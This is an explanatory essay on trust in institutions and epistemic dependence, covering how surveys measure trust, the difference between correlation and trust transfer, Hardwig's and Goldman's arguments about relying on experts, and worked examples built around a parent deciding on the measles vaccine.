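# Trust in institutions, dependence on experts, and how trust spreads from one institution to another

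## Testimony, dependence and trust: the basic ideas

People learn most of what they know from others, including doctors, teachers, newspapers, health agencies and universities, and they seldom have the time or skill to check it. Philosophers study this dependence as a problem about knowledge. Political scientists and psychologists study the trust that goes with it, mostly by asking large samples of people how much they trust particular institutions. Whether trust spreads matters to both groups. For example, a scandal at a university might also make people doubt a health agency.

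A parent might believe that a child should have the measles vaccine at a certain age because the family doctor said so. The doctor took that age from a national guideline, and the committee that wrote the guideline took it from reports of clinical trials that other people ran, some of them decades ago and in other countries. The people who ran the trials relied on laboratories and on the nurses who kept the records, and nobody in this chain has checked all of it.

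### Testimony and dependence

What the doctor tells the parent is testimony. In philosophy, testimony is any statement that a person or body offers as true and on which others may base a belief. A guideline is testimony, and so are a stranger's directions to the station. The parent's reliance on the doctor is called epistemic dependence ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), which means having to rely on another's knowledge or reasons for a belief because one lacks the time, skill or access to check. The doctor depends on the committee in the same way, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that experts depend on one another like this even inside their own fields.

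We rely on other people's word even for basic facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who points out that many of us have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations which show that the lights in the sky are distant bodies. A hearer also cannot usually find out, within an ordinary exchange, whether the speaker is competent and sincere. Plato and Locke thought testimony an inferior source of belief for this reason. An opposing view is that, under normal conditions, a hearer does well to accept what a speaker asserts unless there is some special reason to object. Philosophers disagree about what could justify this default rule. Reductionists hold that it needs support from perception, memory and inference (for instance, from having found speakers right in the past).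 Anti-reductionists hold that testimony gives a hearer a reason to believe in its own right.

Both camps work mainly with simple cases, such as a stranger giving directions, and the encyclopedia's entry deliberately sets aside speakers who have special expertise or who answer to a profession or institution for their accuracy. The parent's case is of that kind. The doctor holds a licence that a medical board can withdraw, has an employer, and can point to the guideline, so the parent has more to go on than her manner. But most of this extra support is testimony from other institutions, and the parent cannot check that either.

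An epistemic authority is a person or body whose word on a subject is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. The doctor is an authority on vaccines for this parent, though perhaps not on mortgages, and she may be no authority for a parent who is an immunologist. Authority depends on how often someone is right, which titles and reputation may not reflect. Deference is adopting a belief because an authority holds it. A parent who reads the trial reports, follows the reasoning and comes to agree with the committee has the same belief as one who defers, but on different grounds.

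### Reliance, trust and well-placed trust

Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be annoyed if it fails to ring, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this contrast from the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added, but they disagree about what. Baier thought it was the other party's goodwill, and Katherine Hawley thought it was commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a person who comes to count on a companion to bring lunch. If the companion brings none, the person has no right to complain. But if the two had discussed the next day's lunch in a way that amounted to a commitment, the companion would owe an apology. Other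 theorists see no need to add anything and hold that to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low.

Hawley's account carries over to institutions fairly easily. A health agency has publicly undertaken to give honest advice about vaccines, so a parent who learns that officials concealed a side effect has a grievance, not just a bad outcome. For reading surveys, though, it is more useful to define institutional trust in the weaker sense, as the willingness to rely on an organisation or profession. In a survey, this is the level of trust or confidence that a respondent reports. No questionnaire in common use separates people who would feel betrayed from those who simply expect good performance.

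People also usually trust a person or institution only to do particular things. For example, a parent may trust a drug company to make a clean product but not to report on its own trials.

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution they trust, so people can trust a source that doesn't deserve it. Wellcome's *Public Trust in Science and Scientific Trustworthiness* (2026), a set of reports commissioned by the British health-research foundation, defines trustworthiness as the qualities that make people, institutions and scientific systems deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts them. It lists expertise, integrity, benevolence, transparency and responsiveness. Trust is well placed when it matches how reliable the source is. If a guideline committee is right nine times in ten, a parent who treats its advice as infallible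 trusts it too much, and one who treats it as a coin toss trusts it too little. When a journal turns out to have published invented data, a fall in trust in that journal is an improvement. Seyd (2025), in *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, argues that misplaced trust is no better than no trust and often worse, because it leaves people open to false claims.

A person can also trust reasonably and still be unlucky. The encyclopedia's entry on trust calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. A patient whose surgeon has expertly forged his qualifications may have justified trust that is not well-grounded.

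### What "trust in science" can mean

Milkoreit and Smith (2024), in *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States*, distinguish trust in scientific methods and principles, trust in individual scientists or groups of them, and trust in the institutions of science, meaning its organised networks and organisations with their norms and procedures. A person can have one kind of trust without another. For example, a parent may think that giving the vaccine to some children and a dummy injection to others, chosen at random, is the right way to find out whether it works, but doubt the particular people who ran the trial. Another may think well of the researchers but doubt the company that paid them or the agency that licensed the product. People who accuse a company of hiding an unfavourable trial are using the standards of the scientific method to criticise an organisation. The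 title of *A science confidence gap* (2017) refers to this combination of great trust in methods and distrust of institutions.

People probably answer questions about scientific methods, scientists and scientific organisations differently, because a method has no salary, employer or political party, while scientists and organisations have all of these or seem to. Respondents asked only about "scientists" also have to choose which kind to picture. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a British survey with separate results for scientists in private companies, those in government and those who work on climate. Seyd points out that some studies measure attitudes to "science" by asking whether people think it brings benefits. This is closer to support than to trust, since a person could be grateful for antibiotics and still doubt a new scientific press release.

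People can understand the same survey question differently even when they share a country and a language, for instance because their schooling differs. Before the 2020 round of the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey of attitudes to science, the polling company Gallup interviewed 101 people in ten countries about how they understood the draft questions. Wellcome's *Questionnaire Development Information for Covid-19 Report* (2021) explains why such interviews are necessary. Respondents have to understand the question, recall something relevant, weigh it, and fit the result to the answers on offer. They can make mistakes at any of these stages, or be swayed by the wish to give a respectable answer.

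### How surveys measure trust

Most surveys measure trust in an institution with one question. The wording varies between surveys in ways that are easy to miss but important.

| Survey | Whom or what the question is about | Word used | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | the people running the scientific community | confidence | not stated |
| Pew Research Center (US) | scientists and other groups | confidence | act in the public's best interests |
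| Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) (US) | the medical system, higher education, newspapers and others | confidence | not stated |
| European Social Survey | scientists | trust | not stated |
| Ipsos (Britain and elsewhere) | scientists | trust | tell the truth |

Surveys also differ in the answers they offer. The General Social Survey offers "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any". Gallup's interviewers read out four options, the lowest of which is "very little", and record "none" only if the respondent volunteers it. The British survey in Research Agenda's report used ratings out of ten. The percentage of people with "high trust" therefore depends partly on which options a survey offers and how many of them the analyst counts as high, so levels from different surveys are not directly comparable. Changes over time in answers to the same, unaltered question are safer to interpret.

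Headlines about trust surveys can easily leave out whom or what respondents were asked to trust. Milkoreit and Smith say that they mean trust in science as an institution, but their main measure is the General Social Survey's question about the people who run it. Someone who admires universities but dislikes their current presidents would have to decide which of the two views to report. Survey questions also differ in what people are trusted to do. Ipsos's question is close to what philosophers call epistemic trust, the belief that a source is likely to give accurate information. Pew's question also covers motives. A respondent might think scientists are accurate but doubt that they have the public's interests at heart.

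In ordinary English, "confidence" and "trust" overlap but are not synonyms. "Confidence" is closer to plain reliance, so one can have confidence in a bridge or in a rival's competence, while "trust" suggests dealings with someone who could let one down. Researchers mostly ignore the difference. Milkoreit and Smith use the terms interchangeably, as does Kikuchi (2026) in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, a summary of Pew's polling. This does little harm as long as the survey question stays the same, but a series based on questions about "confidence" should not be joined to one based on questions about "trust".

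Seyd raises two further objections to single questions. First, trust combines judgments of several traits, such as competence and honesty, so one answer cannot show which judgment changed. The usual remedy is to ask about each trait and average the answers. Second, answers at the bottom of the scale do not distinguish a lack of trust from active distrust. According to RAND's *Examining public trust in science*, someone who lacks trust may merely be uninterested, whereas distrust involves a belief that scientists or their institutions may mislead or act in bad faith. A parent who has never thought about the health agency and one who thinks it corrupt may both answer "hardly any".

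Brady and Schlozman (2022), in *Introduction*, report a more basic doubt from the political scientist Margaret Levi. She worries that answers about government may only reflect whose party is in power, and that answers in any case show attitudes, not actions. Brady and Schlozman reply that the first worry applies much more to government than to institutions outside politics.

### Correlation, shared trends and transfer

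When researchers ask the same people to rate several institutions, they usually summarise the result with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings go together. In the invented example below, five people rate universities and a health agency from 0 to 10.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
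| Health agency | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The average in each row is 5. The coefficient is based on the product of each person's distances from the two averages. Ann is 3 below on universities and 2 below on the agency, which gives +6. Ben is 1 below and 1 above, which gives −1. Carla and Dev each match one of the averages, so their products are 0. Eva is 3 above and 2 above, which gives +6. The products add up to 11. Dividing by 14.1 (the square root of 20 × 10, the sums of the squared distances in the two rows) gives a coefficient of 0.78, on a scale from −1 to +1. People who rate universities higher than others do tend to rate the agency higher too, though Ben is an exception. A coefficient near 0 would mean no such tendency, and a negative one would mean that people who rate universities higher tend to rate the agency lower.

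If all five lower their rating of the agency by two points, its average drops from 5 to 3, but the coefficient is still 0.78. Correlation shows who trusts more than whom, not whether trust is high or low, rising or falling.

Public arguments often confuse three claims about trust in two institutions, which the arithmetic helps to separate. The first is that the same people trust both, which is a claim about correlation. This correlation could arise because some people are more trusting than others in general. Statisticians call this tendency a general trust factor and look for it with factor analysis, a method of finding a few hidden tendencies behind many correlated answers. The correlation could also come from partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties come to trust different institutions.

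Another claim is that trust in both institutions is falling. This is a claim about averages over time, and it can be true even if the correlation between people's trust in one and their trust in the other is zero. Suppose that four people rate universities 8, 8, 4 and 4 and the agency 8, 4, 8 and 4. The correlation is zero, so knowing how someone rated universities doesn't help in guessing how they rated the agency. If everyone then lowers both ratings by two points, both averages fall from 6 to 4, but the correlation is still zero. Polls such as Gallup's and the General Social Survey interview a new sample each time, so we can't tell from their yearly figures whether the same people lost trust in both institutions.

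The last claim, and the only one that describes trust transfer, is that a change in trust in one institution causes a change in trust in another. It implies that people would now trust the agency more if they had not lost trust in the universities. Neither a correlation nor a shared trend establishes this, since a single cause can act on two institutions separately. Brady and Schlozman mention a financial crisis that might lower confidence in both banks and Wall Street. Each could lose trust for its own part in the crisis, without the loss of trust in one affecting trust in the other. A correlation also doesn't show the direction of transfer, because it is the same in both directions, while transfer may run only one way.

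When trust does transfer between institutions, the spillover can be positive or negative. In positive spillover, trust in both institutions moves in the same direction. For example, the parent learns that a company hid data from one of the vaccine trials and therefore trusts the health agency less too. In negative spillover, a loss of trust in one institution raises trust in another, as when the same news gives the parent more trust in a campaign group that had warned against the company. To tell either kind from coincidence, a researcher needs to know what the parent would have thought without the news. The closest substitute is to compare the parent with similar parents who never heard it.

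## Why experts have to rely on other experts

In the measles example, the parent could not check what the doctor told her. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig argued that specialists, despite their training, rely on one another in much the same way, and that science could not produce many of its results if they didn't.

### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig begins by noting that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, but has no evidence for either. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them, because life is short and much of the evidence makes sense only after long training. He counts as evidence anything that helps establish that a claim is true, and he discusses only claims for which evidence exists.

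One person, A, may have evidence for a claim, p, while another, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing p, for instance because B knows that A has done the kind of inquiry that would settle the matter. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe p as well, even if B lacks the talent ever to do that inquiry and cannot judge or even understand A's evidence. He gives his own belief in relativity as an example. He struggled with first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support the theory, yet he thinks it is rational for him to believe it.

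Hardwig defends this step indirectly. If B's belief were irrational, a very large share of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational too, because people there together know far more than any one of them could learn. The more a society knew, the less rational its members would be, which does seem absurd. But the argument shows only that B's belief is better than a guess. How much better depends on B's reasons for trusting A, which Hardwig discusses only briefly. In a footnote he separates merely believing that A has good reasons from having some reason, or good reasons, to believe it, and he leaves aside the "excruciating" practical problem of finding the best experts.

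Hardwig then asks how a layperson should treat an expert. Kant counted thinking for oneself among the basic rules for avoiding error, and Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal. A talented person could escape dependence on any particular expert by studying that expert's subject, but someone who tried this with every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking other doctors about the first one doesn't end the dependence, because the layperson then relies on their opinion of that doctor. A layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection works. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good.

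A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such personal charges matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. When the best experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or settle on a view for reasons that Hardwig admits are not rational.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable and still lead to error. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has pursued a sustained and systematic inquiry, whether or not the resulting views are true. His experts are therefore more likely than other people to be right only in subjects where sustained inquiry helps people find the answer.

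### A result with ninety-nine authors

Scientists, like laypeople, rely on claims they haven't checked. They rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it looks wrong, and a physicist who insisted on checking everything would never reach the frontier of the field. When researchers cite earlier work to support a premise, they are mostly appealing to authority. Hardwig thinks scientists are horrified when a fraud comes to light because each of them has to face how much of their own work rests on work they never verified.

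His main example is a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters* with 99 authors, about short-lived "charmed" particles produced at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, a co-author, told him how the team had worked. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. To analyse the data, the team split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 involving charmed particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the others worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took some 280 person-years, or seven working lives of forty years each.

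Even a physicist who lived that long could not have done the work alone. All 99 authors were experimentalists, and none of them could have revised the theory if the results called for it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built and maintained the equipment. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig admits that particle physics is an extreme case.

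He reduces such cases to a chain of people who each know one thing and take someone else's word for the rest. The invented example below applies this chain to the vaccine guideline.

| Person | Knows from their own work | Takes from others |
|---|---|---|
| A, laboratory scientist | Children vaccinated at twelve months keep making antibodies | nothing |
| B, epidemiologist | Few children here catch measles before twelve months | nothing |
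| C, immunologist | If A is right, vaccination at twelve months protects children | A's finding |
| D, committee member | If B and C are right, twelve months is a good age for the vaccine | B's and C's findings |
| E, family doctor | nothing | D's conclusion |

Nobody in the table holds all the evidence that twelve months is a good age. D and E might still know "vicariously" that it is, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Alternatively, the group of five might know it although no single member does. Accepting the first view means giving up the old idea that knowing something requires having evidence for it, and accepting the second means giving up the idea that knowers are individuals. Hardwig leaves the choice to his readers, though he suspects that they will find group knowledge easier to accept. The only other option is to deny that teams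 of scientists produce knowledge at all, which he finds unattractive, "to say the least".

### Character and the fear of being caught

Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 with *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, which Kappel (2014) reconstructs in *Believing on Trust*. Hardwig now states the principle that if A knows that B knows p, then A knows p. He sets group knowledge aside this time. Without the principle, he argues, we would have to accept one of two implausible claims, either that nobody knows anything in fields with too much evidence for one person, or that people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence. Kappel points out that the principle hardly needs this defence. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if A knows that B knows p, A can infer that p is true. The harder question is how a scientist could know that a colleague in another speciality knows what she reports.

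B can rely on A's findings only if A is competent, has worked conscientiously, and reports the findings honestly. A physicist can learn something about a chemist's competence from her past work, but has little direct evidence about whether she recorded a particular set of measurements faithfully. Hardwig concludes that scientists have to trust their colleagues' honesty as well as their skill. In his 1985 paper, B's reasons mostly concerned whether A had done the necessary inquiry. His 1991 paper adds that B also depends on A's character.

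Hardwig argues that scientists' character matters because the risk of getting caught is not enough to keep them all honest. He says that colleagues detect cheating too rarely, and deal with each other too few times, for self-interest to be enough, and that the official safeguards against fraud are too weak to make up for this. Stricter policing would still leave scientists relying on testimony, because they would have to trust the honesty and care of the referees and investigators who clear suspect papers.

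In 1987 the philosopher Michel Blais argued that self-interest could explain how scientists manage to work together. He used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or cheat. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Over many rounds, a player can cooperate at first and then copy the other's last move, which gives the other a reason to cooperate. Blais treated truthful reporting as cooperation and thought this tactic could sustain it.

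Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* reports several objections to the idea that scientists trust each other because they can punish dishonesty. The objections come from Karen Frost-Arnold's 2013 paper *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*. Some requests for information happen only once, which leaves no later chance to punish a lie. Some researchers cannot tell when a colleague has cheated them. Graduate students and junior staff trust senior colleagues even though they are in no position to retaliate. Frost-Arnold argues instead that scientists count on their colleagues' sense of obligation. Her 2008 dissertation, *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, had already argued that people who trust believe the relationship morally obliges the other person to act as expected, which is why they feel betrayed if that person does not. She supports this with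 the fruit-fly geneticists of the early twentieth century, whose achievements she credits partly to trust. Researchers who share materials or unpublished ideas risk having a colleague steal them, so they trust their colleagues' morals as well as their statements.

These objections show that incentives are not enough by themselves, but a field that punishes fraud more often still gives its members better grounds for trusting one another.

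### Does B really have no evidence?

Hardwig considers a person, B, who believes a claim p because B has learned that an expert, A, has evidence for it. He says that B has good reasons to believe p but no evidence for it, because B's evidence only helps show that A knows what she is talking about. Learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for p itself. A chain of appeals to authority also has to end with someone who has the evidence, since appeals alone cannot establish a claim. In a footnote, Hardwig adds that if B believes p only because A does, and another expert disagrees with A, then A's reasons count against that expert's evidence but B's do not.

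Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it. He holds that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p. He finds Hardwig's arguments for the thesis inconclusive and thinks it fits badly with Hardwig's claim that experts depend on each other. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, explains the conflict. According to Hardwig, it is rational for the parent to rely on the doctor because she has reason to think that the doctor has evidence. But the doctor has only the committee's word, which is not evidence on the no-evidence thesis. The parent's reason for relying on the doctor is therefore false, and if she knows how doctors get their information, she does not even have that reason. Hardwig could reply that the parent should rely only on people who did the research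 themselves, but laypeople often cannot tell who did, and they seem perfectly reasonable in believing a family doctor or a teacher of introductory physics who clearly did not.

Moretti also gives a more direct argument from probability. Evidence for a claim, in the usual sense, is anything that makes the claim more likely given what a person already knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the parent initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the doctor has good evidence for p. The parent considers p 95% likely if the doctor has such evidence and 40% likely if she doesn't, so the parent's overall probability for p is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%. Now the doctor asserts p in her role as a doctor, and the parent becomes 90% sure that she has good evidence. If the assertion has no other bearing on p, the probability of p rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 90%, so the assertion is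 evidence for p. Moretti relies on a theorem by Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche that covers cases like this. He leaves out the social sciences, because a famous economist who predicts a fall in share prices may cause one.

Moretti's best reply on Hardwig's behalf is that "evidence" in the thesis may mean evidence for a whole community. When a hundred doctors repeat the result of one trial, they inform their patients, but the community still has only one trial. Read this way, the thesis is true but much less surprising, because it no longer conflicts with what courts or ordinary people mean when they treat an expert's statement as evidence. This reading also does not resolve the conflict about chains, since a doctor who only passes on the committee's advice does not have communal evidence either.

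Almassi and Moretti seem to be right about the word "evidence". Giving up the thesis also makes vicarious knowledge less paradoxical, because D and E do have evidence, though it is indirect. Hardwig's argument loses little, since he himself noted that most of it needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons logically depend on A's. If someone invented the trial data, the doctor's grounds and the parent's grounds are both worthless, however many people have repeated the result.

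### How blind the trust is

In the 1991 paper Hardwig also held that someone who knows things through others is blind to the reasons that support them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected in 2001 that trust need not be that blind. Listeners can often collect indirect evidence about an expert, such as whether other people confirm what she says or how often her predictions have come true. Jonathan Adler and Elizabeth Fricker made similar objections.

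Hardwig could accept much of this. In 1985 he already required B to have good reasons for crediting A, and much of the indirect evidence is testimony from other experts. Boaz Miller gave a further reply in 2015, which he and Freiman summarise. Scientists sometimes announce discoveries based on defective evidence. Two researchers might each accept a colleague's announcement, with exactly the same evidence that their colleague is reliable, when one colleague has done the work properly and the other has not. Only the researcher who trusted the careful colleague gains knowledge. Miller concludes that part of what justifies a scientist's belief is held by someone else. Goldman's kind of evidence can make people less likely to accept a bad announcement, but they cannot use it to establish whether a particular announcement is sound.

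Kappel accepts that scientists often lack good evidence about their colleagues, but denies that this prevents them from knowing what their colleagues have found. He treats trust as a disposition to accept what a source says without first forming a belief that the source is trustworthy. Such trust can give people knowledge if the source is trustworthy, if they tend to trust the right sources, and if they would stop trusting when they met strong enough signs of trouble. Someone who would have believed anybody gains no knowledge from happening to believe an honest expert. People need not select the right sources themselves, however, and Kappel suspects that social systems often do it for them. For example, a licensing board that removes bad doctors would benefit even a parent who knows nothing about the board.

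Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists do not need to trust one another. In his terms, trusting a colleague means assuming that she actually has good reasons for what she reports, whereas relying on her means assuming only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters without trusting them to hit, since even the best miss more often than they hit. Similarly, a lost hiker will follow directions from an unsure stranger but ask again at the next opportunity. Machery grants that scientists usually do trust their colleagues, but he claims that collaboration would survive if they stopped, provided that they chose whom to rely on by genuine signs of competence and good intentions.

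Most surveys would count Machery's reliance as trust, but it is a weaker attitude, and scientists give something up by replacing trust with it. Suppose a paper's conclusion requires ten separate results, and its lead author thinks each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. She can publish the conclusion and let others test it, but she can hardly say she knows it. Machery would probably not mind, since he thinks knowledge in the strict sense is rare in science anyway. But Hardwig was asking how anybody could know such a conclusion, and reliance does not explain how.

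### Must a colleague earn belief?

These arguments grow out of an older dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker. David Hume, whom reductionists follow, thought that we believe reports because experience has shown us that they usually match the facts. Thomas Reid, his Scottish contemporary, thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear.

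C. A. J. Coady, who sides with Reid, objected that hardly anyone has compared enough reports with the facts to draw Hume's conclusion. Most of what people call common experience is other people's experience, which they learned about from reports. Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that hearers only need grounds for believing a particular speaker on a particular occasion, and do not have to show that testimony is reliable in general. They get these grounds by watching the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. She makes an exception for young children, who have to believe others before they can learn to judge them.

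Tyler Burge sided with Reid, arguing in 1993 that a person may accept what another presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) describes his principle as a priori, meaning that it does not depend on experience of how reliable speakers have been.

For an expert, the two positions differ most when she knows nothing for or against a colleague. Suppose a physicist in the charm experiment receives measurements from a group in another country whose members she has never met. On Burge's view she may accept them. On Fricker's she first needs some grounds, though these may be modest, such as the group's training or its willingness to answer questions about its methods. That requirement is hard to meet with 98 co-authors. The positions move closer together once the physicist knows something about the group. Experts usually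 know which methods in their field go wrong easily and which results have failed before, and this knowledge can cancel a default entitlement to believe that a layperson, such as the parent, would keep.

Machery quotes a senior researcher who discovered that a junior colleague had been making up data. After his exciting early results, she had stopped reviewing his original records because she wanted the findings to be true. Fricker would say that she had stopped doing what justified her in believing him. A defender of Burge could reply that she was entitled to believe him until a warning sign appeared, but would then have to decide whether a run of spectacular results from an inexperienced scientist was one. Unlike the parent, she could also have checked his work. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts on a subject should still ideally judge the evidence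 for themselves, even if this is a poor ideal for everybody else. One reason is that experts who all defer to the same colleague will adopt her mistakes. According to *Value of independence between experts*, groups that draw on more critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis.

Hardwig's position has elements of both Hume's view and Reid's. His 1985 formula requires B to have good reasons for believing A, as Hume would have. In 1991 he wrote that A must trust B, or A will not believe that B's testimony provides good reasons. This puts trust before at least some of the reasons, which is closer to Reid's view.

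### When the trusted party is an institution

A parent who follows a vaccine guideline trusts a committee and an agency, and may not be able to name any member of either. Miller and Freiman describe how philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a group over and above trusting its members. Alexander Bird thinks people can trust the whole scientific community as a unit, because scientists depend so heavily on each other's theories, instruments and software. He borrows the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of organic solidarity, in which people hold together because they do different jobs and need each other, rather than because they think alike. Brad Wray agrees that a group needs this kind of solidarity to be trusted as a unit, but thinks only research teams have it, since most scientists do not depend on the rest of science that closely.

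Karin Knorr-Cetina, a sociologist who studied physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that they trusted "the experiment", meaning the people, the equipment and the process together, more than individual colleagues. Small molecular biology laboratories did not work this way. The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts that a group and its instruments can share the work of finding something out, but he objects to the idea that anything other than the people in the group can know things.

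If Giere is right, trust in a health agency is shorthand for trust in many people the parent has never met. If Bird or Knorr-Cetina is right, the agency can deserve trust that no member deserves individually, as the charm experiment could support a number that many of its authors could not explain. Hardwig's point about character is hard to apply on either view, because an agency has no conscience and its advice depends partly on its appointment rules, funding, and procedures for correcting errors. Honest officials can give bad advice because a law requires them to use poor data, and a dishonest official may do no harm if a colleague has to countersign.

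Helen Longino and Philip Kitcher, whose work Frost-Arnold reviews, argue that biased and self-interested scientists can still produce objective results if their community is organised so that people with different outlooks criticise one another's work. On this view, an institution's trustworthiness depends largely on how it is organised. Schidel likewise argues that trustworthiness depends partly on structure and not only on individual virtue. Hardwig's point still applies to the critics, whose criticism is useful only if they are honest and careful enough.

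People outside an institution may also have much less power over it than colleagues have over one another. For example, a physicist can question a colleague's number at a team meeting, while a parent who doubts the health agency may have nobody to ask. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) contrasts trust among scientists with a case in which an unaccountable institution imposed knowledge from above, and argues that Hardwig's account is a poorer model for democracy than many philosophers have assumed.

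When one institution depends on another, a person can also have good reason to let a loss of trust spread between them. If a university turns out to have invented trial data, and the health agency based its guideline on that trial, the parent has reason to doubt the guideline too. Doubt about the agency is a weaker reason to doubt the university. If the agency hid a side effect from the public, the parent learns something about the agency's honesty but little about whether the university ran the trial properly. If both relied on the same weak procedure, such as a journal's peer review, a failure of that procedure is a reason to doubt both. If the agency's own staff found the fraud, the parent has some reason to trust the agency more than before.

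## How a person can tell which authority to believe

Suppose the family doctor recommends the measles vaccine at twelve months, but a second doctor, in an online interview, tells parents to wait until the child is three. Burge's principle, that we may accept what people tell us unless we have stronger reasons not to, supports both doctors equally, so the parent needs evidence about the doctors themselves.

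Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two rival experts: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of each one's expertise, each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's past record. He was partly answering Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. A person who knows all the literature but is wrong on most of the main questions is an expert only in a weaker sense.

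### What a novice can learn from an argument

The parent could listen to both doctors' arguments, but most of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. Even a novice who accepts the premises usually cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion, especially when the other expert disputes it.

Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the experts argue. If the family doctor answers each of the other doctor's points, and the other doctor never answers hers, the parent may infer that she knows more about the subject, without being able to tell whether her answers are correct. This is a weak sign, because quick and fluent replies can come from practice in debating or coaching by a lawyer as well as from long familiarity with the evidence. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that manner is an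 especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in court cases.

### Counting heads

The parent could also ask how many other doctors agree with each side. How much this helps depends on how those doctors came to agree.

Suppose the parent thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert gets such questions right 80% of the time. The expert is then four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so her assertion raises the parent's odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second expert who agrees, and who is equally reliable and independent of the first, multiplies the odds by four again, and so does a third. Experts are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one expert's answer doesn't help us predict the others' answers.

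| Who asserts the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent experts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three independent experts | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three experts who all repeat one source | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The last row is Goldman's case of a guru with slavish followers. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they all believe the same things, but their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's word. Goldman proves more generally that a second expert's agreement counts as extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who agrees with the first expert 40% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, also adds no evidence.

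Many experts fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise judges for herself with 80% accuracy. If the first has asserted the claim, the second will agree 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Her agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 80% to about 86%. Even without running a trial of her own, she would provide stronger evidence if she read the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and accepted the claim only if it survived them, because she would then sometimes reject a false claim that the first expert had accepted.

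A few experts who judge independently can outweigh a larger group that relies on one source. For example, if each independent opinion counts for 4 to 1, then five doctors who repeat one source in favour of a claim together count for only 4 to 1. Two others who independently reject the claim count for 16 to 1, so it is probably false. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

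Novices seldom know where experts got their opinions. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people with no information on this can reasonably assume that experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often take their views from the same person or group. If ten health agencies recommend a vaccine at twelve months, each may have reviewed the trials, or one may have reviewed them and the other nine adopted its conclusion.

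### Endorsement

A parent who knows nothing about either doctor can ask who vouches for them. Goldman counts both explicit ratings by other experts and credentials such as degrees, licences and professional posts. He treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass a trainee who has mastered the field's basic methods and accepts its basic facts, as the examiners see them.

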